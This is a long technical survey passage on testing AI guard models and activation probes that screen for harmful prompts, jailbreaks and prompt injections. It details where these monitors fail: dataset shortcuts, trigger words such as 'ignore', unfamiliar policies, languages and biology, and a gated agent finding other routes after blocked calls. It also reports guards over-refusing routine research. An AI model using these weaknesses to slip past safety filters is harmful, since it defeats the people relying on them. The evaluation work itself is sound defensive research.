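The new prompts also differ in subject and difficulty. Young's examples include a question about which household chemicals people should never mix, and a plea for a late refund after a grandmother's death. Many policies would allow both requests. Young wrote the prompts to test particular styles of attack, and acknowledges that this may have favoured styles that seemed likely to succeed.

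Neither disputed labels nor the small sample can explain the result for Qwen3Guard. Sampling error on 145 prompts is about ±8 percentage points. Even if a third of the new prompts labelled harmful were really harmless, and Qwen3Guard had correctly passed them all, it would have caught at most 54% of the rest. Its recall on public prompts was therefore a poor guide to its recall on disguised requests.

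The claim about contamination is much weaker, and Young says the study can't prove it. The new prompts might be harder, or Qwen3Guard might have learned the style of public jailbreaks without seeing the test items. To isolate contamination, a tester would need new prompts that match the public ones in subject, difficulty and class mix.

The results are also a poor reason to choose Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. Its drop was small mostly because it had already done badly on the public prompts, where it missed about half of the harmful ones. It also got a third of the harmless prompts wrong, and in 11.1% of cases it replied to the prompt instead of giving a verdict.

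### How guard models compared in 2026

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 models on 79,331 samples from four public datasets. They ranked the models by recall. The four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard came first with 84%, and NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety came second with 77%.

Ranking by recall ignores false alarms, and Qwen3Guard flagged 46% of the safe samples. A program that flagged everything would have ranked first by recall. Its F1 would have been 0.71, higher than eight of the 14 models scored. Nemotron Safety had a higher F1 than Qwen3Guard, 0.761 to 0.756.

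Qwen3Guard's lead also depends on Harsh and colleagues' decision to count its third label, "controversial", as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, Qwen3Guard's recall would have fallen to 47% and its rank from first to tenth.

HarmBench, one of the four datasets, can no longer separate the best models, because each of the top five missed at most one of the 103 prompts taken from it. On 154 prompts from StrongREJECT, four of those models missed none, but the other, Qwen3Guard, missed 70.

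About 85% of the samples, including all the safe ones, came from a single dataset, whose labels Harsh and colleagues derived from automatic toxicity scores. This may help explain why OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B came 13th, with a recall of 25%. On a set of attacks that people had labelled for *CourtGuard*, the same model had a recall of 90% and tied for the highest accuracy. In that test, the model's instructions followed the same definitions of harm as the labels.

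Hu compared four guard models with general-purpose language models on the same items. The guard models raised fewer false alarms, but several missed more of the harm outside the categories they were designed to cover.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, partnered with NVIDIA on another comparison, *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which included several NVIDIA guard models. The company says it carried out the analysis independently. It ran each model on 7,232 prompts from three public datasets, WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest, and averaged the three F1 scores with equal weight, so one XSTest prompt counts about as much as eleven from ToxicChat. It concludes that no single model is best for every use.

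Some models in this comparison may have had an advantage because their training data came from the same source as a test set. WildGuard's developers, for example, built WildGuardTest alongside the model's training data. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) compares three versions of the same guard model design, each trained on a different dataset and tested on all three. On ToxicChat's test set, the version trained on ToxicChat had an F1 of 84%, while the other two had 70% and 69%. On each of the other test sets, the version trained on data from the same source also did best, by about 6 points. A developer can measure this advantage with leave-one-dataset-out testing, training a gate on all the datasets but one and testing it on the one left out.

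## Classifiers that recognise the dataset instead of the harm

Developers usually test a gate on examples they set aside at random from the data they collected. If the harmful and harmless examples came from different sources, the gate can pass this test by recognising each text's source.

### A toy case

Suppose a developer takes 5,000 harmful examples from a collection of role-play jailbreaks and 5,000 harmless ones from an email archive in which every message starts with a subject line. The developer trains a classifier on 8,000 of these examples and tests it on the other 2,000. The intended rule, "flag requests for harmful help", and the unintended rule, "flag anything without a subject line", both get every test case right.

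| Input | Intended rule | Subject-line rule | In the test set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play jailbreak | Flags | Flags | Yes |
| Harmless email | Passes | Passes | Yes |
| Email with a harmful request | Flags | Passes | No |
| Harmless request for a story | Passes | Flags | No |

A clean run on the 2,000 test cases puts the error rate below 0.15%, but only for texts from those two sources.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls such rules shortcuts. They work on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than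 others. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reports the same problem in systems for detecting COVID-19. It attributes the problem to the way developers gathered the training images, and warns that even a good result on outside data does not prove that a system relies on signs of the disease.

### Probes trained on two sources

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained activation probes under nearly the same conditions as the toy case. They trained each probe on one harmful dataset and one harmless dataset, Alpaca, which consists of ordinary instructions. On held-out examples from the same two datasets, accuracy was at least 98.8% for all seven base models. On HarmBench, where every prompt is harmful, the probes caught between 0% and 30.5% of prompts.

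A misplaced threshold could also produce a drop like this, so the researchers tested what the probes were responding to. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of the edited prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the edited prompts from two of the datasets, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless.

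The wording of the requests therefore mattered a lot. Some of the edited prompts may also have looked odd, because the researchers asked for similar-sounding replacements, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", and rephrasing could have removed that oddness too. Either way, the probes were responding to something other than harm.

The same-source test did not require much understanding, since a naive Bayes classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored above 95% on most pairs of datasets. The base models could do better than the probes. When Wang and colleagues asked three of these models whether HarmBench prompts were safe, the answers were right at least 96.5% of the time.

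Classifiers can also use single words as shortcuts. *InjecGuard* (2024) examined detectors of prompt injection, which plants an attacker's instructions in text a model reads, such as an email. Two detectors, ProtectAI v2 and Meta's Prompt Guard, flagged a harmless sentence because it contained the word "ignore", which is common in such attacks. Newer guard models make this mistake less often. On harmless prompts with up to three such trigger words, *Safety Reconstructed* reports false positive rates of 0% to 3.5% for Qwen3Guard and up to 10.6% for Granite.

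### Equally accurate classifiers that fail differently

In the toy case, the test scores don't determine which of the two rules training will produce. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different classifiers that do equally well on held-out data from the same source.

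Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, the number of infections grows at the rate

β − 1/D

where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference. If β is 0.5 and D is 10, the growth rate is 0.4 per day. It is also 0.4 if β is 0.9 and D is 2. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but in the standard model about 48% of the population is infected at the peak in one version and about 12% in the other.

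D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the data reward a shortcut. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, and the marks can reflect information that isn't in the photograph. The most accurate classifier for those photographs has to use the marks, so every training run should end up with the same flaw. When a procedure is underspecified, different runs can have different flaws.

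McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had already measured how large these differences can be. They trained BERT, an early language model, 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, such as when judging whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies that the lawyer visited the doctor.

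A developer who trains several gates and keeps the one with the best held-out score may therefore be choosing almost at random with respect to performance on new kinds of input. A good result on new inputs also applies only to the copy tested. If the developer retrains the gate, even on the same data, the new copy needs its own test.

### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

Leave-one-dataset-out testing shows how a gate handles an unfamiliar source. With K datasets, it works as follows:

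1. Set aside one dataset completely.
2. Train a new classifier on the other K − 1 datasets, and use only those to choose settings such as the threshold.
3. Run the classifier on the dataset set aside and record its scores.
4. Repeat until every dataset has been left out once.
5. Report the result for each dataset as well as an overall figure.

The two datasets in the toy case are too few for this, because leaving out either one removes all the harmful or all the harmless examples from training. A third dataset containing both harmful and harmless emails would expose the subject-line rule.

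A left-out dataset gives an AUC only if it contains both harmful and harmless examples. Otherwise it gives just recall or just a false positive rate.

### The drop on 18 datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied this method to probes that detect malicious prompts. Its 18 datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. They include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract a secret password, and harmless emails and instructions. Fomin merged one very small dataset into a similar one, which left 17 to hold out one at a time.

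The comparison was with five-fold cross-validation, the standard method. It splits the pooled examples into five random parts and tests on each part after training on the other four, so every dataset appears in both training and testing.

| Base model | AUC, random split | AUC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
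| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin gives the gaps as 8.0 to 16.5 points (one point is 0.01 of AUC), though the rounded figures for the smallest model give 16.9. On Llama, the chance that the probe ranks a random malicious prompt below a random harmless one rises 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%.

The results behind this average vary widely between datasets. For six of them, Fomin could compare the probe's accuracy when it had seen none of the dataset with its accuracy on the official test examples after training on other examples from the same dataset. Five of the six appear here, all for Llama.

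| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, source seen | Accuracy, source left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Password extraction | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Half attacks, half harmless | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% attacks | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Harmless emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 30% attacks | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences mean little. Larger differences could affect users. In the Enron row, for example, the share of harmless emails that the probe flags rises from 0.8% to 17.4%.

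The base model also affects how well a probe detects attacks from a dataset it wasn't trained on. A probe that had never seen InjecAgent, a dataset of prompt injections hidden in the results of software tools, caught 98.9% of the attacks when it read Llama-3.1-8B's activations and 0% when it read Qwen-3.5-2B's. It did worse on the larger Llama-3.3-70B than on the 8B model, catching 29% or 65% of the attacks depending on the layer.

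Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier can label those prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. Without these datasets the gap is smaller but still large, averaging 12.5 points of accuracy on five datasets that contain a real mix.

Two features of the study may make the gap look smaller than it is. About 10% of the prompts, all of them harmless, have an exact duplicate in another dataset, so some left-out prompts were also in the training data. To compare base models, Fomin also chose the layer with the best accuracy on the left-out datasets, which a developer couldn't do for new traffic.

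### Thresholds explain only part of it

The accuracy figures use a fixed threshold of 0.5, which accounts for part of the loss. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. But the probes also ranked prompts badly on some datasets. On BIPIA, whose emails, code and tables contain hidden instructions, the AUC was only 0.655.

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B with 29 datasets and five probe designs. AUC fell from 0.998 on familiar sources to an average of between 0.81 and 0.92 on unfamiliar ones. They also reset the threshold for each left-out dataset so that the probe flagged exactly 1% of its harmless prompts, which meant that a poorly set threshold could not explain a drop in recall. At that rate, a simple linear probe had a recall of 97.4% on familiar sources but averaged 38.9% on seven unfamiliar datasets,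 ranging from 93.5% on SafeGuard to 0.5% on AgentDojo, a set of attacks on AI agents.

Their results for single datasets resemble the toy case. All five designs flagged at least 97% of the conversations in APIGen-MT, where a model harmlessly uses tools over several turns, probably partly because many of the tool conversations in the training data were attacks. On InjecAgent, the linear probe caught every attack and a design called MultiMax caught 6.6%, although both read the same base model.

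David and colleagues also note that the overall figure pools scores from different classifiers, one trained in each round, and a score of 0.7 from one may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. One of their designs had an average AUC of 0.844 within individual datasets, but only 0.747 when they pooled the scores from all the rounds. Fomin's headline figure of 0.912 is also pooled, so some of the drop may come from mismatched scales. The results for individual datasets don't have this problem.

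### What the probes may have learned

To test whether the probes could have been recognising datasets, Fomin trained another classifier to identify which of 18 datasets each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing. This shows that the probes could have used differences between the datasets as a shortcut, but not that they did.

That classifier read the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers called features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a single concept. The list for Llama has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are nonzero for any given token. A classifier reading the ordinary activations identified the dataset correctly 89.1% of the time.

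Fomin then measured how much each feature's role depended on particular datasets. If w is a feature's weight in the probe trained on everything, and w₋ᵢ is its weight after retraining without dataset i, then

coefficient retention = the smallest value of w₋ᵢ / w over all datasets i

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0, which falls to 1.9 without one dataset, 1.8 without another and 0.06 without a third. Its retention is 0.06/2.0, or 3%, so nearly all of its weight depends on the third dataset. A feature whose weight changes sign has negative retention.

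Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 50%. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama and 22 (44%) on Gemma. On Llama, the share changes from 14% with a cut-off of 30% to 56% with a cut-off of 70%. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so they would have looked like good signs of an attack in a simple check.

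Low retention does not prove that a feature tracks formatting, because leaving out a dataset can remove a type of attack as well as a style of writing. Six of the shortcuts depended on Mosscap, which supplies nearly all the password-extraction attempts, so a feature that correctly recognised password requests would also lose its weight without Mosscap. When Fomin left out both datasets of plain harmful requests together, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

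The most direct test of the explanation did not support it. Deleting all 14 shortcut features lowered the average AUC on the mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin suggests that other features carry the same information, and does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

The gap may be hard to remove because the information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, as one would expect when a dataset consists entirely of one kind of attack. In another experiment, Fomin found the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best distinguish the datasets and erased them before training the probe. Erasing 16 random directions changed almost nothing, but erasing the dataset directions made performance on left-out datasets worse by 1.75 points. The effect ranged from a gain of 21 points on one dataset of email attacks to a loss of 34 on InjecAgent.

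### Attempts to close the gap

Erasing those directions was one of seven standard repairs that Fomin tried. All but one were on Llama.

| Repair | Change on left-out datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| Delete the 22 shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |
| Train the probe so that a second network cannot name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Balance malicious and harmless examples | 0.0 |
| Give small datasets somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
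| Give each attack category equal weight | −0.8 |
| Give each dataset equal weight | −1.0 |
| Erase the 16 dataset directions | −1.75 |

None came close to closing a gap of at least 8 points. Fomin found no settings for the second repair that both improved accuracy and gave stable results when repeated, but did not search all possible settings.

Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, report that a cruder probe may lose less performance on unfamiliar benchmarks. They tested probes on nine base models, leaving out one of seven safety benchmarks at a time. The best single-layer probe had an AUC of 0.941 on familiar benchmarks and averaged 0.842 on unfamiliar ones. A simpler method, which compares each prompt with the average harmful and average harmless activations and combines the results from all layers, scored lower on familiar benchmarks (0.911) but higher on unfamiliar ones (0.889). Sim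 and Park suggest that a carefully fitted boundary follows the training mixture too closely.

Fomin's results don't support this as a general rule. A method based on class averages classified 76.0% of held-out prompts correctly, compared with 81.8% for the fitted probe, though the class-average method used one layer and a different measure of distance. It did especially badly on instructions hidden in emails.

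Changing what the probe reads helps a little. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) add a short instruction after the user's message that asks the base model to classify that message, and the probe reads the activations at the end of the instruction. This raised AUC on left-out datasets by up to about 4 points, with the smallest gains on Qwen, and they do not claim to have closed the gap. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign".

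### Comparison with off-the-shelf detectors

A probe that does badly on unfamiliar datasets might still be better than the alternatives. Fomin compared the Llama probe with Meta's PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3, and with Llama-3.1-8B used as a judge that reads each prompt and answers "safe" or "unsafe". For a fair comparison, Fomin set the probe's threshold to match each alternative's false positive rate. The last four columns show recall.

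| Detector | False positive rate | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Hidden instructions | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.4% | 37% | 49% | 37% | 100% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 46% | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97% | 29% | 27% | 15% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 64% | 56% | 60% | 54% |
| Llama as judge | 4.4% | 86% | 60% | 7% | 32% |
| Probe | 4.4% | 67% | 63% | 65% | 63% |

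Llama Guard 3 is much better than the probe at catching harmful requests, the job Meta trained it for, and much worse at the other tasks. At matched false positive rates, the probe catches more hidden instructions than Llama Guard 3 or the judge, but PromptGuard 2 catches nearly twice as many as the probe at PromptGuard 2's very low false positive rate. Fomin's claim that probes lead on hidden instructions at matched rates is therefore only partly right. The probe can also check for attacks that arrive through software tools, which neither of Meta's detectors can take as input.

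Two other detectors, both built specifically for prompt injection, failed in opposite ways. ProtectAI's detector flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught only 8% of hidden instructions. Deepset's caught nearly all the hidden instructions but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

The judge's results depended heavily on its instructions. Fomin tested four versions on about 10,000 prompts, a mixture of hidden instructions and harmless text.

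| Instructions to the judge | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic request for a verdict | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Mentions hidden instructions | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Casts the model as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

The second version is better than the first on both measures, so rewording can reduce misses and false alarms at the same time. The security analyst version had high recall, but it also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in BIPIA. A fifth version asked the model to reason before answering, and on the attacks it never reached a usable verdict within its length limit. Someone who tests a judge with a single prompt could conclude that judges catch a tenth of these attacks or nearly all of them, depending on the prompt.

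### How far the result depends on the datasets

Fomin and the other researchers behind *Latent Undertow* and *Prompted to Discriminate* work for Zenity, a security vendor, which is a reason for caution about the comparison with other companies' products. Their employer matters less for the gap, since university researchers found large drops with other datasets and base models.

The size of the gap depends on which datasets a tester chooses. If the datasets resemble each other, leaving one out is an easy test, and performance could drop more in real use. If they are more unusual than the traffic the gate will receive, performance could drop less. Fomin recommends choosing datasets with different kinds of attack and different formats.

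The result for one dataset can also change when the other datasets in the collection change. In Fomin's test with 18 datasets, the linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 2% of OpenOrca, a set of harmless instructions. In the later test with 29 datasets, a linear probe on the same layer of the same model, trained with somewhat different settings, flagged 39%.

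## Unseen policies, domains and formats

Leave-one-dataset-out testing evaluates a gate on data from new sources, but the list of harms usually stays much the same. In use, a gate may also have to apply a new policy, classify material from a specialist field that its training data barely covered, or process a new kind of input, such as a log of an AI agent's actions.

Suppose a bank uses a general-purpose gate on its customer chatbot, and a customer asks which of two shares to buy. Most general safety policies allow the question, but the bank's own policy forbids personal investment advice. An activation probe doesn't take a written policy as input, so the bank would have to label new examples and retrain it. A guard model such as Llama Guard takes the policy as input along with each request, so the bank can paste in its own rules.

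A guard model can apply an unseen policy only if it uses the policy text it is given. If every training example came with the same twelve categories, the model could have learned which requests people usually flag and ignored the policy text. Like the dataset shortcuts in the previous section, this would not lower its score on a test that uses the same categories.

### Guard models and the general models behind them

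*Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* (Liu, Baldini and colleagues, 2026) compared five guard models with the general models they were built from, on a familiar test and an unfamiliar one. The familiar test, Aegis 2.0, has twelve categories of harm drawn from a list that many guard developers use. The unfamiliar test, FinancialRisk, has 2,333 prompts in eight categories, including financial misconduct and disclosure of confidential information. Every model received the policy for each test.

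| Model | F1, familiar | F1, financial | Recall, familiar | Recall, financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.73 | 0.58 | 67% | 58% |
| Its general model | 0.72 | 0.54 | 98% | 98% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 66% | 55% |
| Its general model | 0.83 | 0.81 | 90% | 83% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.84 | 0.65 | 82% | 48% |
| Its general model | 0.82 | 0.81 | 92% | 72% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.84 | 0.70 | 81% | 63% |
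| Its general model | 0.84 | 0.80 | 90% | 79% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 90% | 74% |
| Its general model | 0.83 | 0.86 | 82% | 80% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that guard models do not generalise to unseen policies and that general models consistently beat them there. Their table supports a weaker claim. They report a drop of more than 24 points in F1 in the introduction, but the largest drop in the table is 19. Granite Guardian's F1 barely changes. Llama Guard 3 1B beats its general model on the financial prompts, but this is weak evidence that it works well, because the general model flagged almost everything and flagging every prompt would have scored about 0.55.

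The recall results are more consistent. All five guard models missed more harm on the financial prompts, and each lost more recall than its general model did. Granite Guardian's recall fell by 16 points, but its F1 stayed steady because its precision rose from 80% to 96%.

A lower threshold might recover some of the lost recall. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the general model's higher recall came with more false alarms, and the published verdicts don't show how the guard model would perform at a lower threshold. The comparison is clearer for ShieldGemma 9B, which raised about as many false alarms as the general model it was compared with but caught 63% of harmful prompts instead of 79%. Changing its threshold would therefore not close the gap at that false positive rate.

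The models did worst on the least familiar rules. Averaged over seven models, the miss rate was 57% for a category called financial services impartiality and 17% for personal data, which general policies also cover. The study used only English prompts and did not test whether guard models can judge answers under a new policy.

### Training on altered policies

To make a guard model read its policy, Liu and colleagues changed the policy during training. They started with 24,096 labelled prompts from Aegis and added an altered copy of each, using one of two methods:

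- For 16,344 prompts, they deleted between one and five categories at random and renumbered the rest. If the prompt was harmful, they kept at least one category that it violated.
- For 7,752 harmless prompts, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the policy so that the prompt broke it. For example, a question about whether people may eat any animal became a violation under a new category on the treatment of animals.

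The same prompt is safe under one policy and unsafe under another, so its wording alone no longer determines its label. The researchers trained two small models this way and compared them with ordinary fine-tuning on the original prompts.

| Model and training | F1, familiar | F1, financial | Precision, financial | Recall, financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, untuned | 0.72 | 0.54 | 38% | 98% |
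| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.71 | 99% | 55% |
| Altered policies | 0.87 | 0.83 | 90% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 2B, untuned | 0.82 | 0.81 | 93% | 72% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.75 | 97% | 61% |
| Altered policies | 0.87 | 0.80 | 80% | 81% |

For the 1B model, the altered policies gave a large improvement over ordinary fine-tuning without reducing performance on the familiar test. Training on plain duplicates gave an F1 of only 0.67, so the extra data alone does not explain the improvement. Both alterations were necessary. With deletion alone, F1 was 0.77, and with rewriting alone, the model caught every harmful prompt but had a precision of 50%.

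The results for the 2B model were less encouraging. Its F1 on financial prompts recovered only to roughly the untuned level. On Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful prompts that mixes familiar and unfamiliar categories, its recall was 57%, compared with 64% after ordinary fine-tuning and 74% with no tuning. The method may mostly repair damage from fine-tuning, in which case a developer with a capable general model has less to gain from it.

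The financial test was also not completely new to the researchers, who had used 800 other examples from the same dataset to guide development. On a separate medical test, the 1B model had 99% recall, but every prompt in that test was harmful, and the untuned model had already reached 95%.

The training data also includes altered policies that make a safe prompt unsafe, but none that make an unsafe prompt safe. Liu and colleagues left these out because a harmful prompt may break several rules at once, which makes it hard to rewrite the policy reliably. Operators do relax policies, though, and this training doesn't teach a model to allow what it used to flag.

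### Specialist fields

Guard models' performance varies a great deal between fields. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guard models in *GUARDSET-X*, using examples that covered eight fields and were based on more than 150 published policies. Llama Guard 3 8B had an F1 of 82% on cybersecurity and 14% on code generation. Newer versions sometimes did worse. On examples based on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, F1 fell from 64% for Llama Guard 2 to 33% for Llama Guard 3 8B and 6% for Llama Guard 4. Language models wrote the test examples, so some of the variation may come from the examples' style.

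Biology is harder because dangerous requests and ordinary research can use nearly all the same words. In an August 2026 blog post, *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, LatchBio reported testing six guard models on 73 tasks. The company counted 33 tasks as threats, often with the danger concealed, and 40 as routine research. It ran each guard three times on each task and took the majority verdict.

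Llama Guard 4 caught the most threats, 76%, but refused 55% of the routine work. It classified 43 of the 73 tasks correctly, while a gate that passed everything would have classified 40 correctly. Nemotron refused only 12% of routine work and caught 9% of threats. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard refused 28% of routine work and caught 24% of threats.

Mistral's Shieldstral gives a score instead of a verdict, so LatchBio could try every threshold. None worked well, because the model tended to rank threats below routine work, with an AUC of 0.41.

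The guards often assigned irrelevant categories to the requests they flagged. Qwen3Guard put a project to control malaria mosquitoes under "sexual content", and Llama Guard 4 put an Ebola diagnostic test under "code interpreter abuse". Llama Guard 4 applied its category that covers biological weapons 34 times to legitimate research and three times to threats. The guards refused routine tasks most often when the tasks named a well-known disease or hazard. LatchBio suspects that the guards react to the names, which would be another shortcut.

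The form of the input also caused problems. LatchBio pasted data files into the prompts, and on long genetic sequences WildGuard sometimes repeated meaningless lines instead of giving a verdict. Software that treats a missing verdict as a flag would then block a biologist's request because of its length or format.

The test has only 33 threats, so a recall of 76% is compatible with a true rate between about 58% and 89%. Chance could plausibly explain the difference between Llama Guard 4's flag rates on threats and on routine work. Guessing would often produce an AUC between roughly 0.37 and 0.63 on so few tasks, and Shieldstral's AUC is within that range. There is therefore better evidence that these guards rank biology tasks poorly than that Shieldstral ranks them backwards.

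The tasks come from the company's own benchmark, and most of the guards were not trained for them. Only Llama Guard 4 explicitly lists biological weapons among its categories, and only Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard could take LatchBio's biosecurity policy as input. The results show that an operator shouldn't assume a general guard model covers biology, but they don't carry over to classifiers that developers train specifically for biology, such as those on Fable 5.

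### From chat messages to agents' actions

An agent is a model that uses software tools, for example to send emails or make payments. A gate around an agent has to judge the actions the agent proposes, which are called tool calls. A request for bomb-making instructions is harmful whoever sends it, but a $500 transfer may be what the user wanted or the result of malicious instructions the agent read on a web page.

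Ray (2026) isolated this problem in *What Can Be Enforced?* with 123 pairs of cases. Within each pair the tool call and all the text were identical, but the instruction came from the user in one case and from a tool's output, without authorisation, in the other. A gate given only the action can do no better than chance at telling the two apart. Given the full context, a seven-billion-parameter model rated the unauthorised case as riskier in 116 pairs. A three-billion-parameter model did so in 15 pairs and scored both cases equally in the other 108.

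In another of Ray's tests, Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 85% of violations in a curated set of actions but only 54% of malicious instructions from AgentDojo's attacks on agents, at false positive rates of 9% and 10%. Ray's explanation is that categories of harmful content transfer only partly to the rules that agents must follow.

However, these figures do not measure a move from chat text to tool calls, because the curated set already consisted of tool calls and the AgentDojo items were plain instructions without the surrounding context. For some of those instructions, the text alone isn't enough to tell that an attacker planted them. There were only 35 AgentDojo items, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 37% to 71%.

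A gate on an agent also affects what the agent tries next. In 949 runs of a small agent, Ray found that a gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but only by blocking 78% of tool calls. The share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%. When Ray repeated 389 of the runs with and without the gate, five attacks succeeded only with the gate in place, apparently because a blocked call led the agent to try something else. Testing a gate on a fixed set of labelled actions can't reveal this kind of failure.

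Full agent logs differ even more from the chats developers use to train most guard models. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested several guards on agent logs and on two benchmarks that supply the policy with each case. The table gives F1 scores.

| Guard model | Built for | Agent logs | Set policies | User-defined policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Chat | 7% | 60% | 13% |
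| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Chat | 10% | 4% | 57% |
| AgentDoG 4B | Agent logs | 71% | 61% | 66% |
| PolicyGuard 4B | Policy violations | 7% | 88% | 72% |
| UniGuard 0.6B | Several formats | 66% | 65% | 75% |

PolicyGuard, the best model on set policies, was the worst on agent logs, which suggests that specialised training had moved the weakness elsewhere.

UniGuard is an attempt to make a guard model judge the same case consistently across formats. Pham and colleagues had a language model rewrite 1,000 cases from public datasets in other formats, including longer conversations and logs of one or several agents. They then trained the smallest Qwen3Guard on all the versions. Besides penalising wrong labels, training rewarded the model for representing the same case similarly in every format. It also penalised confidence that did not match how reliably the model judged the case across formats.

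Average F1 on the three benchmarks rose from 24% to 69%, and average calibration error fell from 43% to 8%. Performance on ordinary prompts and answers hardly changed. Most of the gain in F1 came from training on the new formats, since the same data without the two special terms gave an average of 56%.

The main results leave out false positive rates. These matter because a program that flags everything would have an F1 of 67% on a test set that is half harmful, about the same as UniGuard's score on agent logs. The training set also contained synthetic agent logs, so the benchmark tested a new log format rather than an entirely new kind of input. Pham and colleagues do not claim that the model will handle new tools or new areas of harm.

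### Languages other than English

Qwen3Guard's developers report that it covers 119 languages, but *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that multilingual guard models rely heavily on machine translations of English safety data. A model trained on translated examples can learn new vocabulary but still fail to recognize local harms that the English data doesn't cover.

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) started from questions that experts in six African countries wrote to provoke bad answers. GPT-5 turned the questions into policies, and other models wrote conversations that followed or broke them. The researchers then translated the material into ten African languages. These are F1 scores for five of the 15 models they tested.

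| Model | All English | Conversation translated | Conversation and policy translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50% | 45% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 77% | 70% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 64% | 30% | 42% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97% | 85% | 78% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95% | 81% | 52% |

Llama 3.1 8B, the general model that Llama Guard 3 is built on, did far better than Llama Guard in every column, as it had on the financial prompts. The guard model's low score in English is a sign of policy shift, because Abdullahi and colleagues treat Llama Guard as a model with fixed categories. Part of the further loss in African languages may come from bad translations. The researchers removed translations with low automatic scores, but native speakers checked only samples in four languages. *AfriGuard* (2026) reports that small classifiers still do better on English even after fine-tuning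 for African languages.

When policy, language and wording all change, guard models can miss nearly all violations. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used test cases written from AI regulations in 13 language settings. Qwen3Guard 8B caught 44% of the plainly worded violations but only 4% of versions that resembled professional or official enquiries. The 20B version of gpt-oss-safeguard, which received the relevant rule with each case, caught 94% and 72% respectively. The test can't show how much of the difference comes from language.

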